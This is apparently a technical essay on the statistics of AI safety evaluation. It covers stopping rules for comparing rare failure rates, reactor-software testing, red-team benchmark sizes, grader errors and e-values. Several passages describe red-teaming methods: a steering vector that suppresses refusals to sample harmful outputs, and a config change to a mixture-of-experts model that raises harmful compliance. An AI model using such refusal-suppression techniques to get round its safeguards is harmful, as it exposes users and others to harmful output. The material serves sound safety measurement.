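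Winkler and colleagues argue convincingly against default priors, but their example prior makes a 95% approval threshold easy to reach. A prior with that mean and such a long upper tail has to put most of its probability close to zero. It gives the new agent about an 89% chance of being safer than the old one before anyone has taken it. That probability passes 95% after about 110 patients without a reaction, and an agent as risky as the old one would have no reactions in that many patients about 85% of the time. After all 167 patients, the probability is about 96%, compared with 52% under Jeffreys' prior and 22% under a flat one. Winkler and colleagues don't propose an approval threshold, and would use the whole posterior to make a decision. An evaluator who does use a threshold should check how probable her prior makes it that the new model is better, because a prior with the old model's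 rate as its mean can still strongly favour the new model.

They also show that a cautiously high estimate of a test's false-positive rate can make a disease look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the doctors had used the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate in Bayes' theorem, they would have calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. With the average rate from a prior based on expert advice, the chance was 5.3%.

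An evaluator could make the same mistake with the old model. Suppose it has never failed in 3,000 trials. If she treats the upper limit, 1 in 1,000, as its failure rate, a new model could pass after 3,000 trials without a failure. But the two models would then have identical records, so comparing them directly with identical priors would give a 50% probability that the new one is better. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that comparisons based on the rule of three can be incoherent.

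### How much further testing a failure should cost

The evaluator's rule lets her approve a model after a failure if she runs enough further trials. Engineers faced the question of whether to allow this when testing software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The design required the software to fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a set of sensor readings that should cause a shutdown. The utility offered to show this with 99% confidence by running about 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. One of the engineers in the discussions asked what should happen if the software failed on one of them.

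When software failed during a test, the obvious response was to fix the fault and run the whole test again from the start. Restarting disregards the failure, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) point out in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, though it looks strict because the software also gets no credit for its earlier successes. Software with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand has a 1% chance of passing a 4,602-demand test. If the fixes achieved nothing and the developer kept restarting, the software would eventually pass, after about 99,000 demands on average.

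They propose keeping all the results. Starting from a flat prior, they calculate how many demands the software must face in total before the posterior probability of a rate below 1 in 1,000 reaches 99%:

| Failures so far | Total demands needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 |
| 2 | 8,402 |
| 3 | 10,041 |

If the software fails on the first demand, the next test must be 6,634 demands long. If it fails on the 1,000th, the next test must be 5,635 demands long. If it fails on the last demand of the original test, the next test needs only 2,033 demands, less than half as many as the original. Any failure after demand 2,033 makes the next test shorter than the original.

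Littlewood and Wright think that a failed test should always make the next one harder, so they change the requirement to a high probability that the software will survive a given number of future demands, such as 99% for the next 46. A clean test still needs 4,602 demands, but one failure raises the total to 9,229, so the next test is at least 4,627 demands long. The total after one failure rises to 9,450 if the requirement covers 500 future demands and 9,681 if it covers 1,000, with the required probability chosen so that a clean test stays the same length.

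The prediction-based rule is stricter because it depends on the average of the posterior. After r failures in N demands, the average is about (r + 1)/N, so the first failure doubles the number of demands needed to bring the average down to a given level. That failure raises the upper limit proportionally less, from about 4.6/N to 6.6/N.

The difference also affects false approvals. Suppose again that the software's true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 demands and that the fixes do nothing. Under the first rule, it has a 1% chance of passing without a failure and a 2.4% chance of passing with three or fewer, and the chance keeps rising if testing continues. Under the 46-demand prediction rule, its chance of passing is only about 1.05% however long testing lasts, because later chances to pass require an observed failure rate that such software is very unlikely to show.

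Littlewood and Wright give no credit for removing a fault, since nobody knows how much that fault contributed to the failure rate. But they don't account for the possibility that a fix introduces a worse fault, and they admit that their model is not conservative enough in this respect. An AI developer who retrains a model after a failure faces the same uncertainty.

They also warn about the order of testing. The reactor team found it convenient to run the demands in batches, grouping pipe breaks of the same kind. The first failure in such a sequence may not have been the first in a random order, so the team would have to finish the whole set before counting failures. An evaluator who runs her prompts one category at a time should also finish the set before counting.

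### Stopping on the running average

A posterior at least accounts for how much data the evaluator has. In *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression*, Chang (2026) simulated a simpler monitor that declares an event rate to be below 0.5% as soon as the running average is 0.5% or less, starting with the 30th observation. The true rate was 1%, yet the monitor made the false declaration in 78.6% of 1,000 runs.

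Most of these errors did not require many looks at the data. At a rate of 1%, 30 observations contain no events 74% of the time, so their average is zero. These simulated observations were Poisson counts. In a version with yes-or-no outcomes, the figure was 80.8%.

Chang also required a 95% interval for the rate to be less than 2 percentage points wide, which lowered false declarations to 46.6%. This is still poor because an interval of that width can extend far above a limit of 0.5%. The 2-point maximum is also twice Chang's own suggested default, which is double the limit. Requiring the whole interval to lie below the limit is more reliable. Chang proves that this keeps the probability of a false declaration below a level chosen in advance, provided the interval remains valid at every look.

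The evaluator's flat-prior rule would do much better than the running average here. It could not lead to approval until 600 observations had passed without an event, and it would be wrong in about 0.3% of runs. This low figure depends on the true rate being double the limit. A classical sequential test, which compared a rate of 0.5% with one of 0.25%, made no false declarations in the same simulation. But when the true rate was only 0.1%, the test took an average of 1,638 observations to reach a conclusion, compared with 35 for the running average.

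### How little a clean result can prove

An evaluator can use the rule of three to find which failure rates are implausible after a test with no failures, but not to measure how strongly the test favours a better model over the old one, because a better model might also have failed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the strength of this evidence for tests in which people try to provoke harmful outputs.

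Suppose a model produces harmful output on either 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000, and an evaluator runs the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public benchmark, without a failure. She would see no failures 59.4% of the time at the higher rate and 77.1% of the time at the lower one. The likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second, is 0.77. If she thought the two rates equally likely beforehand, she should now be 56% confident in the lower one. A single failure would have given a ratio of 1.54 and left her 61% confident in the higher rate.

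To get stronger evidence she needs more prompts. Let p be the higher rate, rp the lower one, and τ the likelihood ratio that she wants a clean result to reach. Then the number of prompts must be at least

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

Kaur uses r = 0.5 because a 50% reduction is what safety reports most commonly claim.

| Factor by which a clean result favours the lower rate | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 |
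|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The figure of 4,602 is the same as in the reactor test, where it gave 99% confidence. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 1% chance of completing 4,602 trials without a failure, and one that fails half as often has only a 10% chance. A run with no failures therefore favours the better model by only 10 to 1.

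After 3,000 clean trials, the evaluator with a known baseline of 1 in 1,000 and a flat prior would give the new model a 95% chance of being better. A colleague who was evenly divided between "no change" and "half the rate" would be only 82% sure, and would need about 5,900 clean trials to reach 95%. The flat prior reaches 95% sooner because it allows for rates far below half the old one, which would make a clean record much more likely. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much one model could plausibly improve on the last. If the alternative were a tenth of the old rate, about 2,560 clean trials would favour it by 10 to 1.

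A test with no failures can be strong evidence when the possible failure rates are higher. If the two possible rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, no failures in 520 prompts would favour the lower one by about 14 to 1. Kaur concludes that public benchmarks are adequate for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare ones. The largest of the eight test suites in the audit had 2,100 prompts. Kaur assumed the harm rates because developers publish few estimates, but the benchmarks are so much too small for a rate of 1 in 10,000 that better estimates would hardly change the conclusion.

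Besides running more prompts, testers can strengthen a clean result by using a method that makes failures more common during testing. Kaur imagines an expert who could provoke a harmful output from 90% of models with the higher failure rate but only 10% of those with the lower one. If that expert tried and failed, the result would favour the lower failure rate by 9 to 1, about as much as 4,400 ordinary prompts would at a rate of 1 in 1,000. These percentages are invented, and measuring them would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

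### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

Importance sampling is such a method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. A language model's output is partly random, so it can refuse the same prompt thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. When Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and always took its most probable next word, it complied with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

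To avoid drawing so many samples, they build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes refusals less likely. They sample from this version and correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, the unsafe version gives one once in five, and every harmful answer is 2,000 times as probable under the unsafe version. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 answers are harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the total is 0.05 failures in 500 samples, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the evaluator would probably have seen no failures. Angell and colleagues report that their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling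 while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including for rates around 1 in 10,000.

An evaluator could not put importance-sampling results straight into the posterior-threshold rule, because the Beta posterior requires whole failures from independent trials of the model itself. Importance sampling counts failures as fractions, with weights that vary from one to the next. She would need a different statistical model, or an interval for the weighted average that remains valid however often she checks.

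Such an interval would have to allow for failures that the unsafe version rarely produces. The original model might, for example, have a second kind of failure that occurs once in 10,000 samples, while the unsafe version produces it only once in a million. Each instance would count as 100 failures, but an evaluator with 500 samples from the unsafe version would almost certainly see none. Her estimate would look precise but be too low. If she checked it repeatedly and stopped once it was low enough, she would tend to stop before seeing any of these failures.

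Limiting the weights would make a valid interval much easier to construct. Angell and colleagues can mix the two models' probabilities at each word. If half the mixture comes from the original, the weight can at most double per word, but that still permits a weight of about a million after 20 words. If the evaluator instead tossed a coin to decide which model wrote each whole answer, and calculated the weights from the resulting mixture, no weight could exceed 2. The drawback is that about half her samples would come from the original model, where failures are rare.

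Comparing two models is harder because each needs its own unsafe version. If the new model's version missed a kind of failure that the old model's version found, the new model would appear safer even if both models failed equally often. The evaluator should therefore build and tune both versions on separate prompts before the comparison begins. She would also need the probability that each model assigns to every word, which outside testers often cannot obtain.

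Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, too few to verify a rate of one in a million. They also found that harmless-looking rewording could change a prompt's failure rate by several orders of magnitude. So even with an accurate estimate for each test prompt, an evaluator would also need to know how often users send each kind of prompt to calculate the model's overall failure rate.

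## Failures that are clustered or wrongly graded

An evaluator who approves a new model when it has 0 failures and the other model has 4 relies heavily on each of those four failures. The false approval rates for rare failures are calculated on the assumption that failures are real and independent. If one fault caused several of the four, or the grader was wrong about them, the posterior can pass 95% on very little evidence.

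### One fault, several failures

Suppose a corrupted file on the test server makes whichever model is running fail four trials in a row. If the old model is running, the evaluator sees four failures for the old model and none for the new one, and approves the new one, even though all four failures have the same cause. When the models are equally good, the file is equally likely to affect either one, so the first cluster gives a false approval rate of 50%, compared with 6.25% for four independent failures.

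If the first cluster hits the new model, the evaluator can still approve it if the next three clusters all hit the old model, making the count 4 failures to 12. This happens in 1 of the 16 possible orders of four clusters, and it brings the share of equal models she approves within 16 logged failures to 56%, compared with about 14% if failures were independent. Smaller clusters do less harm, but if failures come in pairs, the first four still all belong to the old model a quarter of the time.

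Clusters matter less when there are many of them. If every fault causes four failures, the standard deviation of the new model's lead is twice what the evaluator calculates, so a calculated Z of 1.645 should be 0.82. An evaluator who looks only once would then approve about 21% of equal models instead of 5%.

The simplest fix is to count distinct causes. The evaluator logs the four failures from the corrupted file as one, and waits until the old model has failed for four separate reasons. She should decide which failures belong together without knowing which model produced them, because merging the new model's failures more readily would make that model look better.

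But counting causes can also hide a real difference. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) studied language models that send each word through a few of many small "expert" networks. An operator can make such a model faster by changing one line of its configuration to use fewer experts. They sent one model, Qwen1.5-MoE, 472 harmful requests, each with an instruction not to refuse. Using three experts per word instead of four turned 101 safe responses harmful and raised the share of harmful responses from 46.6% to 65.0%. Making the change only while the model read the prompt and chose its first word reproduced 91% of that increase, so most of it had a single source. An evaluator who logged all this as one failure would miss the increase. Evaluators should merge failures that occurred together because of an accident of the test, but not failures that users would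 encounter just as often.

### Repeated runs of the same prompt

Running the same prompt many times can also produce clusters of failures. Kher and colleagues (2026) tested a model that refused most of their 100 harmful prompts more than 95% of the time. But they estimated a 90% probability that it refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time. Running such a prompt 50 times would produce about 49 failures.

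Whether this is a problem depends on what she wants to know. If she only cares about these 100 prompts, repeated runs are independent once the analysis gives each prompt its own failure rate, and the 49 failures are good evidence about one prompt. If the prompts stand in for the millions that users will send, that prompt was in the test partly by luck, and running it again does not average out that luck.

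Statisticians express the loss as a smaller effective number of trials. With N trials, m runs of each prompt, and a correlation ρ between two runs of the same prompt,

effective trials = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 1 prompt in 100 makes a model fail 10% of the time and the others never do. The overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and ρ, the correlation between trials on the same prompt, is about 0.10. If the evaluator runs 250 prompts 20 times each, her 5,000 trials give about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. Running 5,000 different prompts once each avoids this loss. When both models fail on the same prompts, some of the chance variation from the choice of prompts cancels in the comparison.

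Repeated runs are still needed to learn how often a particular prompt fails. In another of Kher and colleagues' case studies, an AI agent answered 17 of 27 web-search questions correctly on a single run. After repeated runs, the most probable number of questions it answered correctly more than 90% of the time was 6.

Kher and colleagues use a separate Beta distribution for each prompt, which works badly for rare failures if the priors are flat. If a model passes all ten runs of each of 100 prompts, the posterior mean failure rate is 1 in 12 for every prompt, so the average is also 8.3%, despite 1,000 trials without a failure. A hierarchical model, in which the evaluator estimates one shared prior from all the prompts, would avoid this. Kher and colleagues leave this to future work.

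At each step, Kher and colleagues' sequential method picks the prompt whose next result should most reduce uncertainty about how many prompts have a pass rate above a threshold, such as 95%. It therefore runs some prompts far more often than others, and if an evaluator pooled the results, the failure rate would partly reflect those choices. To compare two models, they propose choosing each prompt for both models at once, so that it is run equally often on each. In a simulation, this identified the better model in 84% of tests, compared with 73% when rotating through the prompts.

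### What grading errors do to the split

Kher and colleagues also point out that if the grader is random, the estimated pass rate describes the whole evaluation pipeline, not just the model. Even a perfectly consistent grader can be wrong, and when failures are rare, most of the outputs it flags may be harmless.

Let p be a model's failure rate, s the share of its failures that the grader catches, and f the share of its harmless trials that the grader wrongly flags. Then

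flag rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the old model fails 1 trial in 10,000 and the new model fails half as often. The grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless trials. In 10,000 trials of each model, it flags about 11 for the old model and 10.5 for the new one. The new model accounts for 48.8% of the flags but only 33.3% of the real failures, so the two models look almost equally reliable.

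With perfect grading, a test with a single look and a 5% false approval rate would need about 54 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement. That takes roughly 360,000 trials of each model. With this grader, the same test would need about 11,500 flags, from 5.3 million trials of each model.

A grader that wrongly flags the old model more often than the new one can create an apparent improvement, whereas equal rates of false flags only hide real improvements. Suppose both models fail 1 trial in 10,000, and the grader wrongly flags 10 in 10,000 of the old model's trials but only 4.5 in 10,000 of the new one's, perhaps because the new model explains its actions more politely. The flag rates are then 11 and 5.5 in 10,000, as if the new model failed half as often. The posterior-threshold rule would approve the new model within 22 flags 66.5% of the time, compared with 17.5% if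 the grader treated the two models equally.

### How often graders are wrong

Several recent studies compared automated safety graders with human reviewers. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examined AI agents with and without memory of earlier tasks. *SARSteer* (2025) tested a method for making audio-language models safer. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested language models for weaknesses that depend on a request's language and time frame. The table treats the human labels as correct.

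| Responses | Harmless responses wrongly flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, no memory | 35 of 772 (5%) | 4 of 83 (5%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 112 of 678 (17%) | 2 of 177 (1%) |
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 (14%) | 3 of 186 (2%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 10 of about 76 (13%) | 26 of about 194 (13%) |

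The last row differs from the published error rates of 3.7% and 9.6% because those are shares of all 270 responses. Dividing instead by the numbers of harmless and harmful responses, respectively, estimated from the reported precision of 94.4%, gives about 13% for both.

These samples contain many more difficult cases than ordinary work does, so the rates probably overstate how often a grader would flag routine trials. But if 1 in 10,000 trials is a real failure, a grader that wrongly flags even 5% of trials would produce 500 false flags for every real failure. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example where harmful responses were rarer. Its graders flagged 352 of 1,435 responses to harmless prompts, while human annotators found only 45 harmful ones, so at least 87% of the flags were false.

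The first two rows are more worrying for a comparison because the same grader wrongly flagged harmless responses almost four times as often when the agents had memory. Memory raised the share of unsafe responses by 20 percentage points by the grader's count, but by 11 points by the human count. *Remembering More, Risking More* correctly describes the flagged rate with memory as an upper bound on the true rate, but upper bounds on each rate do not bound the difference between them. *SARSteer* likewise argues that because its grader mostly errs by over-flagging, the measured safety improvement is, if anything, too small. That follows if the grader over-flags equally with and without the safety method, which the combined counts can't show.

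An evaluator cannot assume that graders err in the same direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language models on human rights, three of four graders missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, one by as much as twenty to one. The fourth wrongly flagged more than it missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that graders' accuracy on responses to adversarial prompts depended strongly on which model had written them, and that many graders performed close to chance. Averaging several graders did not produce a clear correlation with human ratings.

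Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had two annotators check the grader's results for two of the models without knowing which configuration had produced each response. Harmful responses on Qwen1.5-MoE rose by 18.4 percentage points under the grader's labels, and by 13.6 when the annotators counted only clearly harmful answers. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the increase shrank from 6.6 points to 2.5 and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the gap came from partial answers, which the grader nearly always labeled harmful. The configuration change had made such answers more common, so the grader's strictness raised the measured rate of harmful responses more for the changed model.

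### What human review can repair

If people review every flag and discard the false ones, f drops to zero. In the example with the halved failure rate, the new model's share of the confirmed failures returns to one third. The work is manageable because reviewers would read only about 770 flagged trials out of the 720,000 in the test. They should not know which model produced each trial, and they should finish before the evaluator calculates the posterior.

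Reviewing the flags doesn't recover failures that the grader missed. If the grader misses the same share of both models' failures, the split stays correct and the test only takes longer. But if it catches all of the old model's failures and half of the new one's, two models with equal failure rates will again appear to differ by a factor of two.

To detect this, someone has to look at trials that the grader passed. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) proposes sending randomly selected cases to human reviewers and using their labels to correct the automated ones. The method's error guarantee depends on the random selection, not on the graders' accuracy, and it held in simulations even when all the graders were misled on the same 8% of cases. Those audits used about 500 to 1,500 human labels. But at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000,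 500 randomly chosen trials have only about a 5% chance of including a failure. An evaluator of rare failures would do better to audit suspicious-looking trials with a higher, known probability and weight the results accordingly, or to plant known failures from both models and measure how many the grader detects.

She can also calculate how much grading error would overturn her result. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed language models, does this for its own labels and compares that amount with how often a second grader disagrees. In OpenAI's comparison, Astra had 34 serious flags and Sol had 73. If all of Astra's flags were real, about 24 of Sol's would have to be false for the posterior to fall below 95%. Graders can be wrong that often. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, 39% of the flags on agents with memory were false. But almost all the mistakes would have to be in Sol's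 flags. If each model had the same number of false flags, removing them would increase Astra's advantage.

### Separating bias from repeated looks

Vaccine researchers have measured how much systematic bias matters compared with repeated looks at the data. They use negative controls, conditions that a vaccine is not believed to cause, such as leukaemia or hypothermia. If a monitoring system signals that the vaccine raises the risk of one of these, the signal is presumably false.

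In *Bayesian Safety Surveillance with Adaptive Bias Correction* (2023), Bu, Schuemie and colleagues tested a posterior-threshold rule on six American health databases covering more than 360 million patients, using 93 negative controls. The rule signals harm once the posterior probability that a vaccine raises a risk passes 95%. They compared it with MaxSPRT, a standard sequential test in vaccine monitoring, which sets its threshold in advance to keep false signals at 5% over a planned series of looks at the data.

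In simulated data without bias, MaxSPRT gave false signals 4.0% to 6.6% of the time after 24 monthly looks, depending on how well the analyst had predicted the length of the study. In real records on the HPV vaccine, its false signal rate exceeded 50% in two study designs that compared vaccinated people with rates from the previous year without adjusting for age or sex. With a correction for bias, the posterior rule's rate stayed near 5% across the designs. In slides about the published version of the study, Bu and colleagues summarise the rates as about 27% for MaxSPRT and 5% for the corrected posterior rule.

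The true effect on a negative control should be zero, so the correction treats any estimated effect on one as bias. Bu and colleagues use all 93 controls to estimate the distribution of this bias, including its typical size and spread. At each look, they subtract this distribution from the vaccine's estimated effect on the condition of interest.

Suppose the estimated effect is 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The uncorrected posterior probability of harm is 99.4%. If the biases of the controls average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the corrected effect is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the probability drops to 71%. Even with unlimited data on this condition, the probability would rise to only 75% if the estimate stayed at 0.5, because its exact bias would still be unknown.

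The 5% in Bu and colleagues' result is an observed rate, not a guarantee, so it does not show that a posterior threshold limits false signals under repeated looks. Uncertainty about the bias makes a 95% posterior harder to reach, much as a sceptical prior does. Without the bias correction, the posterior rule still beat MaxSPRT in many cases, but by less.

*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, separates the two problems more clearly. It applied MaxSPRT and a similar bias correction, separately and together, to nine monthly looks at data on the H1N1 influenza vaccine. The table gives the share of the 93 negative controls that produced a false signal.

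| Correction | Compared with the previous year | Compared with the same people at other times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| Repeated looks only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Bias only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the comparison with the previous year, correcting for repeated looks removed 9 of the 26 false signals, while correcting for bias removed 16. Comparing people with themselves left almost no bias to correct. (Each control is worth about 1 percentage point, so the small differences in the last column mean little.)

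An evaluator makes a similar comparison with the past if she tests the new model today but takes the old model's failure rate from last year's report. The prompts, grader or test software may have changed since then, which could bias the comparison. Running both models side by side, in random order, removes much of this bias.

She can also run her own negative controls by testing the old model against itself. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran unmodified models with the prompts in a different order, and in 84 comparisons the share of harmful responses never changed by more than 2.75 percentage points. The test setup is therefore unlikely to explain a rise of 18.4 points. But such a rerun cannot reveal a grader that favours the new model's style, because both runs contain only the old model's responses.

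Rare failures also make it hard to estimate bias from controls. *Non-parametric Bayesian mixture model to study adverse events of COVID-19 vaccines* (2023) uses 36 negative controls, each with at least 300 reports, to correct for over-reporting of side effects. An evaluator with a few failures per control would need many controls and have to assume that their biases resemble the bias in her main comparison. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* calls this assumption "a leap of faith", though a smaller one than assuming no bias at all.

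### When the test differs from real use

Correcting for repeated looks limits how often chance produces a wrong answer about the trials the evaluator runs, but those trials may still not resemble what users will do.

Suppose the old model fails 4 in 10,000 tasks of every kind. The new model fails 1 in 10,000 coding tasks but 8 in 10,000 web-browsing tasks. If 90% of the test tasks are coding and 10% are browsing, the new model's failure rate is 1.7 in 10,000, less than half the old one's. If users do 30% coding and 70% browsing, its failure rate is 5.9 in 10,000, higher than the old one's. The new model would still pass a valid sequential test on the first mix, and more trials with that mix would only make the result more certain.

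Such differences between prompts are plausible. Kher and colleagues compared two language models on 80 prompts and found that the grader preferred each about half the time overall. But it preferred one model at least three-quarters of the time on 23 prompts, and the other at least that often on about 20, so a different selection of prompts could have made either model win.

If the evaluator knows how often users do each kind of task, she can weight the categories to match. In the example, she would weight browsing at seven times its share of the test. Each browsing failure would then count for more, and the result could depend on one or two of them, so she would need more browsing trials. Weighting cannot account for a kind of task that the test leaves out.

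## Rules that limit false approvals under repeated checking

Suppose the failures the evaluator records are real, independent and drawn from the right mix of tasks. She can then keep the false approval rate below 5% in two ways. She can replace the posterior with a measure of evidence that rarely grows large by chance, however often she checks it. Or she can set the test's maximum length in advance and raise the threshold to account for the number of checks she plans to make. The first method lets her extend the test whenever she likes, while the second usually approves more of the good models if she keeps to her plan.

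### Betting on the next failure

An evaluator who expects the new model to fail half as often as the old one can treat the test as a series of bets. She starts with $1. Each failure by the old model multiplies her money by 4/3, and each failure by the new model multiplies it by 2/3. If the two models have equal failure rates, the next failure is equally likely to come from either, so the average multiplier is 1 whatever has happened so far. Statisticians call a process with this property a martingale.

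Her money is also a likelihood ratio. If the new model fails half as often as the old one, the next failure comes from the old model with probability 2/3. If the rates are equal, that probability is 1/2, so the ratio is 4/3.

She approves the new model when she has $20. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often this happens by chance. To prove it, suppose she stops betting when she reaches $20, or after N failures if she has not reached it by then. Every bet was fair, so her average holding when she stops is still $1. She has at least $20 in the tests that reached the threshold and at least nothing in the rest. Therefore

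1 ≥ 20 × P(she reaches $20 within N failures)

and the probability is at most 1/20. N can be as large as we like, so the 5% limit also holds for a test with no end. The proof still works if the average multiplier is below 1. An e-process is any running measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whenever the experimenter stops.

This protection slows approval. In *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) show that the average wait is approximately the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average logarithmic gain per observation. They checked this with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, tested against a fair coin with a threshold of 20. The formula gives 65.6 tosses, and the average over 200,000 simulated tests was 68.2. Individual tests varied widely, with a standard deviation of 53 tosses.

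For a new model that halves the true failure rate, the average gain is (1/3) ln(2/3) + (2/3) ln(4/3), or 0.057 per failure, and the wait is about 53 failures. If the old model fails once in 1,000 trials, that takes roughly 35,000 trials of each model.

### Averaging over bets instead of choosing the best one

The evaluator may not know how large an improvement to bet on. Suppose she bets that the new model fails a tenth as often as the old one, but it really fails half as often. Each failure by the old model multiplies her money by 1.82, and each failure by the new model multiplies it by 0.18. On average, the old model fails twice for each failure by the new one, and three such failures leave her with about 60% of what she had. A lucky early run could still take her to the approval threshold, but her money usually shrinks and she will probably never approve the model. Polson and colleagues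 simulated a similar mistake, betting on 80% heads with a coin that landed heads 55% of the time. None of their 500 runs reached the threshold for calling the coin unfair within 300 tosses.

Calculating the likelihood ratio for whichever alternative best fits the results increases the rate of false rejections. Polson and colleagues simulated 10,000 tests of a fair coin, each with up to 500 tosses, and stopped a test as soon as the ratio reached 20. They falsely rejected the fair coin in 4.2% of tests when they fixed the alternative in advance at 65% heads, and in 22.5% when they fitted it to the same tosses.

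The fitted ratio fails because it counts the winnings of the best bet even though the experimenter didn't have to choose that bet beforehand. After one toss it equals 2 whichever side comes up, so its average is 2 instead of 1. If the first five tosses all match, it reaches 32, and this alone happens 6.25% of the time.

The evaluator can avoid the problem by averaging over many bets. She divides her dollar among them, each on a different improvement, and lets each share grow or shrink separately. Every bet is fair when the two models' failure rates are equal, so their total is fair too. A Bayes factor is this kind of average, with the prior determining how much she stakes on each alternative.

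### A version for rare failures

Let s be the split of failures, the probability that the next failure belongs to the new model. A bet on a particular s multiplies her money by 2s when the new model fails and by 2(1 − s) when the old one does. If she spreads the dollar evenly over every s between 0 and one half, her evidence after x failures by the new model and y by the old is

E = 2 ∫ (2s)ˣ (2(1 − s))ʸ ds, with s running from 0 to ½

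This equals the flat-prior posterior probability of being better, multiplied by 2ᵐ⁺¹ and divided by the product of m + 1 and the number of ways to choose x of the m = x + y failures. When the failures split 0 to 6, it is 18.1, just short of the threshold, and at 0 to 7 it is 31.9.

The limit also holds if the new model is worse, because she always bets on an improvement and so loses money on average. If the true split is t, the average multiplier for a bet on s is 2[ts + (1 − t)(1 − s)]. This equals 1 when t is one half and falls as t rises, because s is below one half. With a true split of 0.6, for example, a bet on one third loses about 7% per failure on average.

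For Bayes factors that compare two unknown failure rates, the general guarantee holds only on average over a prior for the common rate. Using the split also avoids this problem, because equally good models have a split of one half whatever their common failure rate. The 5% limit therefore holds at every common rate. This is exact if the evaluator picks a model at random for each trial.

The table compares this rule with the posterior-threshold rule. The last two columns, calculated by counting orders of failures, apply to the averaged ratio.

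| Failures by the new model | Old-model failures needed, posterior above 95% | Old-model failures needed, averaged ratio above 20 | False approval rate so far | Approval rate so far if the new model halves the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 1.4% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 9 | 14 | 1.7% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 11 | 16 | 1.8% | 21.5% |
| 5 | 12 | 18 | 2.0% | 24.7% |
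| 6 | 14 | 20 | 2.1% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 15 | 22 | 2.2% | 30.2% |

If testing never ends, the false approval rate settles at about 4%. It stays below 5% because the evidence usually jumps past 20 rather than reaching it exactly.

The extra failures can take a long time to collect. If the old model has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the new one never fails, the posterior rule approves after an average of 4,000 trials of each model, and the averaged ratio after 7,000. If the old model's failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the averages are 40,000 and 70,000. With a budget of 5,000 trials of each model and an old failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of approving a new model that never fails is 73.5% under the posterior rule and about 24% under the averaged ratio.

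### Why the flat-prior posterior gives no such limit

When the new model has 0 failures and the old model has 4, the posterior probability that the new model is better is 96.9%, or odds of 31 to 1, but the averaged ratio is only 6.2. Both calculations start with the average probability of the data over all the splits in which the new model is better, which is 31/80. The posterior odds divide this by the average over all the splits in which the new model is worse. That average is only 1/80, because many of those splits describe a new model so much worse that it would almost certainly have failed by then. The averaged ratio instead divides by 1/16, the probability of the data if the models are equally good.

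The posterior odds that the new model is better also fail the fairness test. They start at 1, and after the first failure they are 3 if the old model failed and 1/3 if the new one did. If the two models have equal failure rates, the odds after that failure average 1.67. Ville's proof needs an average of at most 1, so an evaluator who stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 has no guarantee that the false approval rate stays within 5%.

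### Setting thresholds for a planned test

Clinical trial designers more often use a group-sequential design, in which they fix the schedule of looks and calculate how strong the evidence must be at each one. In the earlier example with common failures, the evaluator looked after 500 and 1,000 trials of each model, and a 95% threshold at both looks gave a false approval rate of 8%. Requiring a posterior of about 97.0% at both looks would lower that rate to 5%. Stuart Pocock proposed constant boundaries of this kind in 1977.

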